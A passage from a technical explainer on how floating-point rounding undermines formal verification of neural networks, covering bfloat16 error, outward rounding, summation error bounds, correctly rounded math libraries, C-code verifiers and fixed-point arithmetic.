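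The argument that rounding errors are small also weakens at lower precision. Some hardware uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits. Rounding a sigmoid output between 0.5 and 1 to this format can change it by about 0.002. On [−0.5, 0.5], the sigmoid's least-area upper and lower lines are about 0.001 apart, so the computed output can fall outside a relaxation that is sound in exact arithmetic.

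### Remedies and their cost

Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations. It needs both a lower and an upper result for every operation, so it at least doubles the arithmetic. To account for errors in the network's calculations as well, the verifier must move each activation's upper line up and its lower line down by the largest error of the routine that computes the activation.

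Sums are harder because of the order of addition. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. A verifier can avoid that search by using a standard error bound that holds for every order. For a weighted sum of n terms, the rounding error is at most about

n × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of the terms' absolute values).

With 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, this gives 0.006. The actual error is usually much smaller because many individual errors cancel, but the verifier would have to allow for the worst case at every neuron and carry that allowance through the later layers. *TAO* (2025), which checks whether different devices have run the same network correctly, computes such limits for each operation separately. It does not combine them across the network, on the grounds that this is impractical for deep models.

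Better math libraries would help with activation functions. A correctly rounded routine returns the floating-point number nearest to the exact value, so its error is known and its result is the same on every machine. It also keeps an increasing function from decreasing, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Manino and colleagues point to CORE-MATH, a library of such routines whose algorithms have machine-checked proofs. SoftSign would still fail if a program computed it in two steps, because each step rounds separately.

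Another approach is to verify the network's actual C code, including its order of operations. Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools answered 11 per cent of the tasks correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Giving the tools code for the mathematical functions hardly helped.

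Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, avoids the problem with sums because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no number exceeds the available range. Szász and colleagues mention it as a possible way to certify deployed networks. But developers must first convert the network and then verify the converted version, including its approximations of the exponential and other smooth functions.
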